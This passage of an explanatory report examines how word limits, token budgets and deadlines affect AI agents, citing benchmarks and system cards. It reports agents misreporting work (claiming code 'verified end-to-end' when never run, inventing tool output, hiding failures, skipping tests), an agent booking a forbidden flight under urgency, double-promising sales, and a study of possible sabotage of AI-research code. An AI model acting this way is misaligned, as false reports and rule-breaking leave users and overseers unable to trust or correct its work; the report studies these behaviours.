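| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Seven of the twenty models never exceeded the word limit, but 44% of all the briefs did. The models that stayed within the limit often wrote far less than it allowed. GPT-6 Astra's longest brief, for example, was 2,504 words. The limit may also have served as a target for at least one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 2,090 words with the limit and fewer than 1,800 without it.

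### A drug trial in 150 words

Suppose a family doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a drug and asks an agent to cut a 300-word account of its trial to 150 words. In this invented trial, 400 people with gout received a new tablet and another 400 received a placebo. Within six months, 18% of those on the tablet had another attack, compared with 25% of those on the placebo. The trial excluded people over 75 and anyone with kidney disease.

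The difference is 7 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 12.7 points. If the true difference were 12.7 points, the doctor would need to treat about 8 people to prevent one from having another attack. If it were 1.3 points, the doctor would need to treat about 77.

| Part of the account | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
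| Background on gout and older drugs | 150 | 70 | 0 |
| How the trial worked | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Whom it excluded | 30 | 0 | 0 + 30 |
| Main result | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Side effects | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total words | 300 | 150 | 150 |

Both versions meet the limit and contain only true sentences. Version A reads more smoothly because it introduces the subject, but a doctor who relies on it could prescribe the tablet to an 80-year-old with failing kidneys without learning that the trial included no such patients. Version B omits only background the doctor already knows. A newspaper reader might need a sentence of that background, so the right cut depends on the reader.

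The agent could fix version A by adding "in adults under 75 with healthy kidneys" and "though the true reduction could be anywhere from 1 to 13 points," which takes 19 words. It could submit 169 words if the 150-word figure was only a guess, or cut 19 words from the background if it was a hard limit.

### What models leave out

Real summaries have a similar weakness. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models sometimes left out details that limited the scope of a finding, which made the conclusion broader than the research supported. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones, although all ten are now old. This comparison was between models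 and people, not short and long summaries, so it doesn't show that word limits cause the problem.

Giskard, a company that tests AI models, found in its 2025 Phare benchmark that instructions to answer briefly made most of the models it tested less reliable about facts. In the worst cases, resistance to hallucination (presenting false information as true) fell by 20%. Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false assumption in a question takes more words than going along with it. The benchmark asked models for short answers but did not enforce a length limit.

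*MA-Bench* shows how much a specific word limit can lower a brief's score. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs, and an AI judge checked each brief against them. A perfect brief scores 1, and one that meets no requirement and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 0. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the limit, 18 of the 20 models scored higher, and the average gain was 0.098. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.514 to 0.699.

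Some of Opus 5's gain probably came from text that the software had previously cut off. GPT-6 Astra never reached the limit, so the software cut nothing from its briefs, but removing the limit still raised its score from 0.485 to 0.562 and made its briefs three times as long. The stated limit had led the model to leave out useful material, even though it had nearly 700 words to spare on average.

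According to the judge's explanations, about 60% of the unmet requirements were outright omissions and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. A reader who checks only whether the sentences are true would therefore miss most of the failures. However, models also omit things when they have no word limit, and the scoring doesn't account for the reader's time. The researchers chose 3,000 words because real briefs of this kind are about that long, and a commander may well prefer that length to 7,000 words with a somewhat higher score.

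Length and accuracy should be scored separately. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) scores 35-word explanations of scientific concepts on whether the model kept to the word count and, separately, on whether it explained the concept correctly. Version A of the drug trial would pass on length, and could pass on accuracy too if the judge checked only what it included.

### Limits that the model knows about

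A model that knows about an enforced limit can plan an answer that fits. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built this effect into a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each query and how many tokens it may use. Let b be the budget and B* the number of tokens the model needs to finish its answer when told b. They assume that ln B* follows a normal distribution with mean λ and standard deviation s. The value of λ depends on the question, the model and how strongly the stated budget shortens the answer. The chance of finishing is then

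π = Φ((ln b − λ) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected quality is

Q = π·F + (1 − π)·T,

where F is the quality of a finished answer and T the quality of a cut-off one. F can also change with the stated budget, because a model that knows it has little room may write a different answer.

As an invented example, suppose the budget is 200 tokens and s is 0.5. A model that isn't told the budget typically needs 400 tokens, and its finished answers have a quality of 0.8. A model that is told the budget typically needs 150, but compression lowers the quality to 0.7. A cut-off answer has a quality of 0.1 in either case.

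| | Budget not stated | Budget stated |
|---|---|---|
| Not enforced | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Enforced | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Stating a word limit more than triples the expected quality of the answer if software will enforce the limit, but only makes the answer worse if nobody will. A requester who adds a casual guess about length, which nobody will enforce, therefore gets a worse answer, unless they value shorter text for its own sake.

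The researchers tested 12 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 38,869 queries. They stated and enforced 11 different budgets, from 10 to 4,000 tokens. They also tested a default that stated no budget but still stopped the model at 4,000 tokens. On ordinary questions, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the budget grew to about 4,000 tokens. That rise combines the effects of stating and enforcing the budget.

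The router's terms for the effects of budgets were moderately useful. On familiar kinds of query, the router achieved 60.9% of the possible improvement over random choices with these terms and 58.3% without them. On unfamiliar kinds, it achieved 48.1% with them and 43.0% without them.

### Token caps from 1,000 to 32,000

Token caps limit a model's reasoning as well as the text the requester reads. Zeng and colleagues gave six models mathematics problems and let them write up to 256,000 tokens. They calculated how accurate each model would have been under smaller caps by counting every answer longer than the cap as wrong. The models were not told about the smaller caps or stopped when they reached them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

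| Cap in tokens | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3 Flash | Step Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 92.2 | 91.4 | 87.3 |
| 32,000 | 80.0 | 91.4 | 80.2 |
| 16,000 | 55.9 | 90.4 | 71.7 |
| 8,000 | 38.5 | 73.8 | 63.2 |
| 4,000 | 21.0 | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 25.8 |

Of the six models, Qwen 3.6 Plus was the most accurate with the full allowance, but it used the most tokens, averaging about 18,100 per problem. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4,800 and lost almost no accuracy when capped at 16,000. Step Flash did best under the smallest caps because it answered easy problems briefly. Accuracy fell most on the hardest problems, and with a cap of 1,000 tokens, no model solved any problem from the AIME, a difficult American math competition.

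These percentages show how long the models' answers are when the models are under no pressure to be brief. A model that knew about the cap might take a shorter approach, so the percentages don't show what it could do in that case.

In a separate test, the researchers enforced a cap without mentioning it. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 62.4% with a cap of 8,192 tokens to 31.9% with a cap of 2,048, which cut off 93% of its attempts.

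They also told some models to "Think for maximum 2048 tokens." Gemini 3.1 Pro got 54.4% of the problems right with that instruction and 88.0% with an 8,000-token budget. Gemini 3 Flash got 35.1% right with the instruction, compared with 31.1% calculated by cutting its unrestricted answers at about the same length, so it apparently gained little from being told the limit. Software may also have been cutting answers off, although the researchers describe the instruction as soft, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the AIME problems averaged 2,020 tokens, just under the maximum.

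### When shorter is just as good

Much of what models write is unnecessary. After training that discouraged redundant reasoning, Qwen3-4B got 62.3% of the same problems right with about 2,000 tokens each, a third of what it had used before. In another example, a larger Qwen model had to find a number from its common factors and multiples and add up its digits. The original and retrained versions both got the right answer, but the original used 7,434 tokens and the retrained one used 1,339. The original repeatedly worked out the same factors and checked the result in several forms.

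It is still easy to cut the wrong part. The researchers also tried removing the passages where a model was least confident, then training other models on the shortened reasoning. Accuracy fell by 33 to 51 percentage points. In one of the two training sets, the number of self-corrections, such as "Wait" or "Actually", had dropped from 8.5 per example to 0.6. Some of the removed passages were pointless repetition, but in others the model caught real mistakes, and the filter did not distinguish between the two. An editor who treats every expression of doubt as padding would damage the drug-trial summary in much the same way.

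A refusal can be short without losing anything. In the router experiments, Qwen3-Coder-30B did best on security queries, such as harmful requests, with a budget of 120 tokens. At that budget, it scored only 40.5% on ordinary questions. A safe reply to a harmful request is often a brief refusal, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that even a cut-off refusal is often safe.

Answers that consist of a single fact or a yes or no also lose little, provided the model has enough room to work them out. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues left questions with such answers out of *LIFEBench* because they wanted answers that could reasonably vary in length. Cutting a longer text may remove only repetition, restatements of the request and background the reader already has. Extra length doesn't guarantee better coverage. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the longest briefs in *MA-Bench* but came fourteenth of the twenty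 models under the limit.

Shortening text does the most harm when the reader needs a complete list, when a qualification changes what the main finding means, or when the model needs the space to reason. The shop's security review meets all three conditions.

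## What agents give up to meet a deadline

The shop owner also wanted the review by five o'clock. Minutes are harder for a language model to judge than words, because a report's text shows its length but not how long it took to write.

### What an agent can know about time

A language model has no internal clock. It can read the time if its harness provides a tool for that, or infer it from clues such as timestamps in a log. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how much agents depend on these clues by asking them how long a finished job had taken. With the clues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. Without them in the job's record, the factor rose to 5.4. For Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, it rose to about 2.6. Most of the error for the two GPT models came from short exam questions.

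A clock helps an agent meet a deadline only if the agent checks it. In one run, the researchers gave Fable 5.1 a hard question and asked it to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, noted that it wanted to pace itself against the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes.

Agents also misjudge how long a job will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models predicted durations four to seven times longer than the actual ones, giving minutes for work that took seconds. The models presumably learned about durations from text about people, who might well need those minutes. In pairs of tasks where the harder-looking one wasn't necessarily slower, the models did no better than chance at telling which would take longer.

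Newer agents forecast their times more accurately. Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes for the 222 tasks in *AgentTime*, and their median times were 13, 6 and 10 minutes. But between 63% and 83% of each agent's forecasts were too high. By contrast, the models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated how many tokens they would use. Overestimating time could make an agent stop too early. If the shop's agent estimated that the second password file would take half an hour, it would submit the review at 4:40 without opening the file, even if reading it took two minutes.

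Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work on each task "for a full" 20 minutes, or some other period, but let them stop earlier or later. Each agent tried each task with three different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
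| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. When given the longest period, it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after using about 30% of the time. Stopping early was often reasonable, because on nearly two-thirds of tasks each agent scored the same with the longest period as with the shortest. But on one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour.

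Astra kept to the requested time much better, but it didn't always use that time to work. The researchers read 49 of its runs that finished on time, all on tasks that involved more than answering a question. In 11, Astra was still making progress near the end, and in 24 it was rechecking earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Someone who says "spend an hour on this" usually means that the job deserves an hour's effort. An agent that sleeps for the last forty minutes follows the instruction literally but makes that person wait for no benefit.

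### Negotiating against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) studied deadlines that cut the work off, unlike a request to fill an hour. Two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer and had to agree on seven terms, including salary, holiday and location, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time at 150 words per minute, the speed of ordinary speech, so an average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds. The shortest deadline left room for about six messages.

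When the researchers stated the deadline only at the start, the agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When each message also came with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left", they reached one in 32%. The same model could negotiate briefly, since it reached a deal at least 98% of the time when it had a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit. Agents told the deadline only once exchanged an average of 6.7 messages before the negotiation ended, although five were nearly always enough for agents under a message limit.

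With the countdown, the first offer's combined value to both sides differed by only 0.2%, but the odds that an offer was accepted were about six times as high. To meet the deadline, the agents mainly had to stop holding out for a slightly better deal.

A third group saw no countdown but received the message "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" before each reply. These agents reached more deals than those with the countdown, and the difference was clear at 360 seconds and across the three deadlines combined. Sehgal and colleagues argue that a model with a countdown must still turn the remaining time into a decision to concede, simplify its proposal or accept, whereas the urgent message prompts that decision directly.

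The results of two later tests fit this explanation only partly. In one, the researchers repeated the original deadline at every turn. In the other, they told the agents to estimate the remaining time from the number of words exchanged. The tests ran separately, each with its own comparison groups. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Deadline stated once | Added help | Countdown |
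|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, deadline repeated | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.1, told to estimate | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, deadline repeated | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to estimate | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Telling GPT-5.1 to estimate the time helped it more than an accurate countdown did, perhaps because the instruction also told it to base its strategy on the estimate. The same instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini. The researchers didn't examine the models' internal activity, so they can't say why the two differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely reached a deal with or without the countdown, so it may have been bad at this negotiation rather than at judging time. All of these models are now at least about a year old.

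The urgent message stayed the same from the first minute to the last, so it was often premature. That did little harm in a game where running out of time meant losing the deal. But in the shop's review, a constant instruction to hurry could make the agent submit at ten past four with most of the code unread.

### One tablet, two buyers

An agent that hurries can also break its promises to other people. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) simulated a marketplace like eBay in which 100 agents bought and sold second-hand goods. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market and ran each copy for another week, with one of five models controlling 20 of the agents. In some copies, those agents had only their ordinary instructions, which were to list only items they owned and describe them truthfully. In others, the instructions also required at least three sales within five days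 and two purchases within three days.

With the added demands, the tested agents committed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 under the ordinary instructions. They also tried to promise a single item to several buyers more often, 107 times compared with 71, with increases for all five models. The marketplace didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so each seller had to keep track of its own promises. In one run under ordinary instructions, a GPT-5.5 agent promised its only tablet to two people.

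Much of the increase reflects busier trading, since attempts per hundred deals rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6. However, the number of attempts that the agents carried through rose faster, from 58 to 95. The share of the tested agents' completed purchases in which the seller had overstated the item's condition, didn't own it or had promised it to someone else also rose, from 14% to 19%.

Wang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of deadlines, because the added instructions also set sales and purchase targets and capped the price of each purchase. An agent told to make three sales might have overpromised just as often whatever the deadline. The targets weren't very effective either, since only 12% of the agents given them met both, compared with 7% of the agents that weren't.

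Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, combined several kinds of pressure, including deadlines, failing tools and tasks that no agent could complete within the rules. Their results therefore can't show the effect of a deadline alone, but one example suggests that stressing urgency can lead an agent to break a rule. The agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine o'clock without using a plane, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed its urgency, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". With the same deadline but without that emphasis, it refused.

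### Deadlines that make late work worthless

Whether an agent should give anything up to meet a deadline depends on how much value the work loses by being late. Suppose the shop's agent can submit a partial review worth 45 points at five o'clock, or a fuller one worth 75 at ten past. If each minute of delay takes away one point, the later review is worth 65 and the agent should continue. If the only developer who could fix the flaws leaves at five, the later review may be worth nothing that day, and the agent should submit what it has. England's four-hour hospital target was closer to the first case, because a patient seen late still benefits from treatment.

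*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studies deadlines that make late answers worthless. Automated laboratories have many such deadlines. For example, a laboratory may need to stop a chemical reaction after 35 seconds, whether or not the model directing the experiment has finished thinking. If the answer is late, the software takes a preset action instead, such as rejecting the sample. The value of an on-time answer is therefore how much it improves on that preset action.

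Multiplying the average value of a model's answers by the share that arrive on time can overstate what the model delivers if it thinks longest about the cases where its answer matters most. Suppose the answers gain 0.2 on average and half arrive on time, so the product is 0.1. If the on-time answers gain 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the model delivers only 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025.

Let π be the share of answers that are valid, t the share of those that arrive on time, and V_on and V_late the average gains of punctual and late answers. The product of the averages overstates the delivered value by

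B = π·t·(1 − t)·(V_late − V_on).

In the example, every answer is valid, so B is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. This error is zero if all the answers are on time, if none are, or if late and on-time answers are worth the same on average. If late answers are worth less on average, B is negative and the product understates the delivered value.

Barazandeh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 1,200 invented decisions about whether to accept or reject a laboratory sample. Accepting a good sample scored 1, accepting a bad one scored −1, and rejecting a sample scored roughly zero. The model answered each question once directly and once with the option of thinking first. The researchers then used the recorded arrival times to work out what a 2.1-second deadline would have discarded.

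About 45% of the answers with thinking switched on would have met the deadline. Those answers gained 0.051 on average, compared with 0.251 for the late ones. The naive prediction was a gain of 0.073, which the formula puts 0.050 above the delivered gain of 0.023. Even when the researchers compared only similar decisions, the prediction was 0.047, about twice the delivered gain. Answering directly delivered about 0.048.

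Of the answers that met the deadline, 96% used no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time. The researchers can't tell how much of that gain came from the thinking and how much from the kinds of decision that led the model to think. When they repeated the test on 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more, but answering directly no longer had an advantage.

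A better model can deliver less for the same reason. In another test weighted towards harder decisions, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were worth 0.454 on average, but it delivered only 0.047 within 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering without thinking, delivered 0.284 in the same time. When the models had four seconds or more, a faster and more expensive version of Opus delivered the most.

Software can request a quick answer and a considered one at the same time and use the considered one if it arrives by the deadline, so it doesn't have to choose in advance. On recorded answers, this beat the better single method by 0.008 on average and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone, but a live test was inconclusive. The shop's agent could do something similar by sending its findings shortly before five, saying which file it hasn't read, and then continuing to read.

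An agent can't control all of the delay. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor with a deadline of 45 seconds. The share of its considered answers that arrived on time fell from 79% with 8 requests at once to 1.4% with 56, although the processor produced three times as much text per second in total. An agent that had learned how long its work usually takes would have badly underestimated the time it needed on the busy machine.

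### When a cut-off makes care look like failure

A time limit can also mislead whoever judges the work. unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026) describes a preliminary study by Xinya Du to test a suspicion that Claude deliberately does worse work when it helps with AI research. Du had Claude Opus 5.5 write faster kernels (code that runs on graphics processors) for eight kinds of AI model. To pass, the code had to compile, give the same results as the original on new inputs, and run faster.

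Some prompts contained only the task. Others added that the code would help train a new model, and a third set also said that nobody would review the code. In the first round, the pass rate fell from 92% with the plain prompt to 69% with both additions. The agent also worked longer, averaging 865 seconds instead of 608, which makes the drop look less like sabotage.

Du suggested that the agent may have spent the extra time checking its code, but hasn't confirmed it. If so, a tight time limit could make a more careful agent look like a worse programmer. For example, if the software stopped every run after 12 minutes and counted unfinished ones as failures, a run of average length with the plain prompt would finish in time, but one with both additions would not.

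The gap in Du's pass rates may have been partly chance. It narrowed in a larger rerun, which didn't establish whether the pass rate had fallen at all. In that rerun, the agent did worse when told only about the training than when also told that nobody would check. That result is hard to explain if the agent sabotages work when it thinks no one is looking.

Du's other test involved much shorter jobs. The agent had to find an error planted in the training code of a small language model, and it succeeded in all 81 attempts. With both additions to the prompt, the agent took 19% more steps on average, but the median time stayed at about a minute and a half.

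## Unfinished work declared complete in coding and research

Stopping early does more damage when the agent reports that it has finished, because the requester then has no reason to allow more tokens or to wait before relying on the work. Coding and research agents sometimes report unfinished work as complete, but a budget is only one possible reason, and several of the best-documented cases have no evident connection to one.

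### Code that only looks finished

Suppose the owner hears about the password flaw and asks an agent to fix it and add tests. The agent has to write a function that checks whether a reset code matches the customer's account. It could instead write a stub, a placeholder that has the right name but does no real work. If the stub accepts every code, the reset page works smoothly but the flaw remains.

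Programmers often use stubs or simplified versions while they build the rest of a program, and these do little harm if they are clearly labelled. For example, the agent might write a check that works for resets by email but not by text message. An owner who knew this could switch off resets by text message until the rest was ready. But if the agent just calls the simplified version "the fix", the owner opens the shop with half of the flaw still there.

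Tests can also hide unfinished work. Most testing software lets a programmer mark a test as skipped, and a skipped test doesn't count as a failure. An agent that can't get the text-message test to pass could skip it and report, truthfully, that no tests failed.

An agent might also write the whole fix and never run it. Code that looks correct can still fail because of a renamed file or a missing database password, and a single run would often reveal this within a minute. Skipping that run saves very little, so a tight budget is a poor reason to skip it.

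### Research with fewer runs than the requester asked for

In research, the missing part is often a quantity. Training a model involves random choices, so researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods using ten seeds each. The new method scores 2 points higher on average, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. With n seeds per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

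2 ± t × 2 × √(2/n),

where t is about 2.10 for ten seeds and 2.78 for three. Ten seeds give an interval from 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the new method probably helps. Three seeds give an interval from −2.5 to 6.5, so it could easily be worse. If the agent runs only three and reports just the average, the researcher sees the same 2 points.

Smaller samples have a similar effect on searches for rare problems. If a fault affects 1% of the shop's orders, an agent that checks 500 of them has less than a 1% chance of missing it, compared with 37% for an agent that checks only 100. Either agent could truthfully report "no faults found", so the owner needs to know how many orders were checked.

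An agent can also review papers it hasn't opened by working from their abstracts or from search results. Its summary may get each main finding right but miss a condition that appears only in the methods, just as the short account of the gout trial left out which people the trial excluded.

Some agents' reports justify running a smaller experiment than requested by citing a limit that nobody set. Sentences like "Owing to time constraints, we used three seeds" are common in papers by people, who often did run out of time. A model may write one because it suits the genre, though that is a guess. The sentence makes the smaller experiment seem unavoidable. The person who requested the work can recognise the excuse as false, but a colleague who reads the report later probably can't. Good counts of how often agents drop seeds or invent deadlines are hard to find.

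### Claude Mythos 5 in 886 sessions

False reports about code are better documented. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version and had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems. In 16 of them (1.8%), the model had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't.

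Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report after some changes to the workflow that produced it. Claude checked the code's data types and the connections between the workflow's steps, and simulated its list of permitted actions. It was also supposed to run the workflow but didn't, and it told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end" and should work. The user ran it immediately and got an error. Claude then acknowledged that it had relied on offline checks and that watching a real run would have caught the failure.

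Anthropic mentions no budget, deadline or token limit in this case, and gives no details of the other 15. The 16 cases therefore show that a leading model sometimes claims to have finished when it hasn't, but they aren't evidence that budgets cause this.

Given the sample size, the true rate is plausibly between about 1.1% and 2.9%. At 1.8%, someone running 50 sessions a week would get about one false report weekly. The real figure could be higher, because Claude did the searching and counted only clear problems. A false report is also easiest to notice when the user tries the work in the same session, as this one did. But Anthropic's staff may give the model harder jobs than most people do.

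In 41 cases from the same sample, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. While monitoring a new software release, for instance, it reported no errors after searching for only one kind, and about 77,000 errors of another kind built up under different names. In three cases it invented details. In one of these, it described a security problem as established, although the session it had opened to test for the problem contained no activity.

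A model can also call its work verified when it has changed that work since the last check. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude translated a set of safety prompts and then submitted its code as "verified by tonight's run", although it had changed the code after that run. The user had to push Claude to run the final version. Anthropic chose this session to represent typical use and considers it largely successful, which suggests that such lapses can occur in work that otherwise goes well.

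### When a model has to report its own failures

Anthropic also tested how honestly models summarise failed work. It took transcripts from earlier training runs in which a model had misled the user about problems such as failing tests or missing features. It then gave each transcript to another model as if it were that model's own work and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models left out the failures in more than half of their summaries. Mythos 5 was slightly worse than Opus 4.8, but much better than the other Claude models tested.

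In this test the model only had to describe work that had already ended, so stopping too early and misreporting the result are separate faults. An agent that stops at 30,000 tokens can still say exactly what it left out, and an agent can hide a failing test even after using a million tokens.

A further test asked models to run code, read a file or query a database without giving them any tool to do so. Mythos 5 honestly said that it had no tool in 87% of 500 such prompts, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. In the rest, it made up the output and led the user to believe that it had used a tool. Anthropic built these prompts from ones that an older model had got wrong, so models would probably invent output less often on ordinary requests. When a prompt referred to something missing, such as an attachment the user hadn't included, Mythos 5 avoided inventing the content 82% of the time.

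Mythos 5 did much better on questions that resemble the shop's password flaw. These looked easy, but answering them correctly required following function calls through several files of code. It missed only one, performing about as well as Opus 4.8. This shows that a capable model can open the second file when nothing discourages it. However, Anthropic describes this and its other tests of diligence as simple and short, and expects models to cut corners most often in long sessions.

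The problem continued in the next version. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model often exaggerates the completeness of its work, fails to verify important claims and states guesses as facts when it could easily check them. Anthropic considers the model's weaknesses relative to its research staff more modest than those of some earlier models, but gives no count comparable to the 16 in 886.

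In the September card, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 at diagnosing real problems that Anthropic's engineers had once solved. Both models had the same token budget, so the budget alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic says one possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 tended to run somewhat shorter investigations, but it doesn't think this had much effect on the score.

### Lifting a limit of 5 million tokens

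*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets more directly, with a real limit. It gave agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to process in each of three tasks: extracting details from product listings, judging how relevant a product was to a shopper's search, and telling AI-written documents from human ones. Ten models each attempted every task twice, for a total of 60 runs.

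Asking a large model about every item would have cost far too much. Using Claude Opus 5 for the shopping searches would have cost about $17,273. The agents had to build something cheaper, such as a small specialised model or an ordinary program, and use it to answer everything. Sonthalia and colleagues call this "bottling". Opus 5's bottled solutions to the shopping task cost about $26 on average and achieved roughly 82% of the model's usual score.

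Each agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens. Output tokens counted double, and cached input tokens counted as one-tenth. The harness stopped any run that used up either allowance, as the instructions warned, and the agent could check what remained at any time.

The harness cut off 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit. In eight of those, the agent hadn't delivered the required file of answers, so it scored no better than an agent that had done nothing. Four of those eight runs were by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, a summary of its reasoning mentions monitoring the budget. The model then started a script to label thousands of examples through paid calls to itself, and soon ran out of tokens.

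Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the budget still stated but no longer enforced, to see how the limit had affected scores. The table gives the average scores for four combinations of model and task, with the repeated runs replacing those the harness had cut off. A perfect score is 1, and guessing on AI detection scores 0.5.

| Model and task | Limit enforced | Limit only stated | Share of the score from answering items directly |
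|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, AI detection | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI detection | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shopping searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

Some agents, but not all, were evidently close to a good solution when the harness stopped them. In the experiment, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved by answering items directly, and removing the cut-off reduced that number only to 47.

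Even the large gains may be partly due to luck. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only the runs that had hit the limit, many of which had gone badly, and each repeat was a fresh attempt. A second attempt would probably have improved some of those scores even with the limit in force. Repeating the 21 runs under both conditions would have separated the effect of luck from the effect of the limit.

The other 39 runs ended because the agent called a tool to mark the task complete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the ten models at bottling, often did this early. In one run on the shopping searches, it opened an input file of about 2.6 million items and saw the first 49 lines, along with a warning that the display had cut off the rest. It concluded that there were only 49 items, answered those, and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

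Claude Sonnet 5 made a less obvious mistake in both attempts at extracting product details by using a small ready-made model without training it for the task. The attempts scored 0.194 and 0.113, although Sonnet 5 scored 0.444 when it answered items itself. The first attempt used 4.68 million tokens, but the second used only 1 million, which left most of the budget for a better approach.

### Research agents that end their runs early

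Agents were already stopping with time to spare in older tests of machine-learning research. In *MLE-bench* (2025), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues gave agents 24 hours for each of 75 past data-science competitions. With two of the three harnesses, agents often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, even though they were told to keep improving their entries. The third harness kept prompting the model to improve its score, and it won the most medals when the three were compared using GPT-4o. The harnesses also differed in other ways, so persistence may explain only part of the gap.

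Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Most of the models frequently stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then tested a version of the agent that couldn't submit early and was told to work step by step. The score of OpenAI's o1, which had been stopping too soon, rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had rarely stopped early, fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because the instructions changed too, we can't credit o1's whole gain to removing the option to submit early.

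Those models are several generations old, and there is little evidence about current research agents. Bottling is machine-learning work, but it differs from running a study or reviewing a literature. The system cards include a few more examples but no data on how common such cases are.

In one case, Opus 4.8 had to make a small language model train faster. It averaged a 32.6-fold speed-up over about 30 attempts, compared with 50.7-fold for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The transcripts show that Opus 4.8 typically made one round of follow-up improvements, judged the result sufficient and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

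Outside testers have found weaknesses in open-ended research, though not specifically a tendency to stop early. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed Mythos 5 making poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did below-expert work on a task that required open-ended research and a written report, but very good work on a task with a clear numerical score. An agent can use a score to check whether it is still making progress, but in a literature review it has to judge for itself when it has read enough.

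### Four reasons for an early stop

A transcript may end too soon for at least four reasons: the agent believes it is near a limit, the harness cut it off, the agent can't do the rest, or it misjudges what a finished result requires. Under each explanation, the agent would respond differently to a change in conditions.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
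| Belief about a limit | The number that the agent sees, with enforcement unchanged | The stopping point moves with the number |
| Actual cut-off | The enforced limit, with the stated number unchanged | The agent continues past the old stopping point |
| Lack of ability | The resources and encouragement to continue | The agent uses more but achieves little more |
| Misjudging "done" | The description of a finished result, with the budget unchanged | The agent supplies the missing parts |

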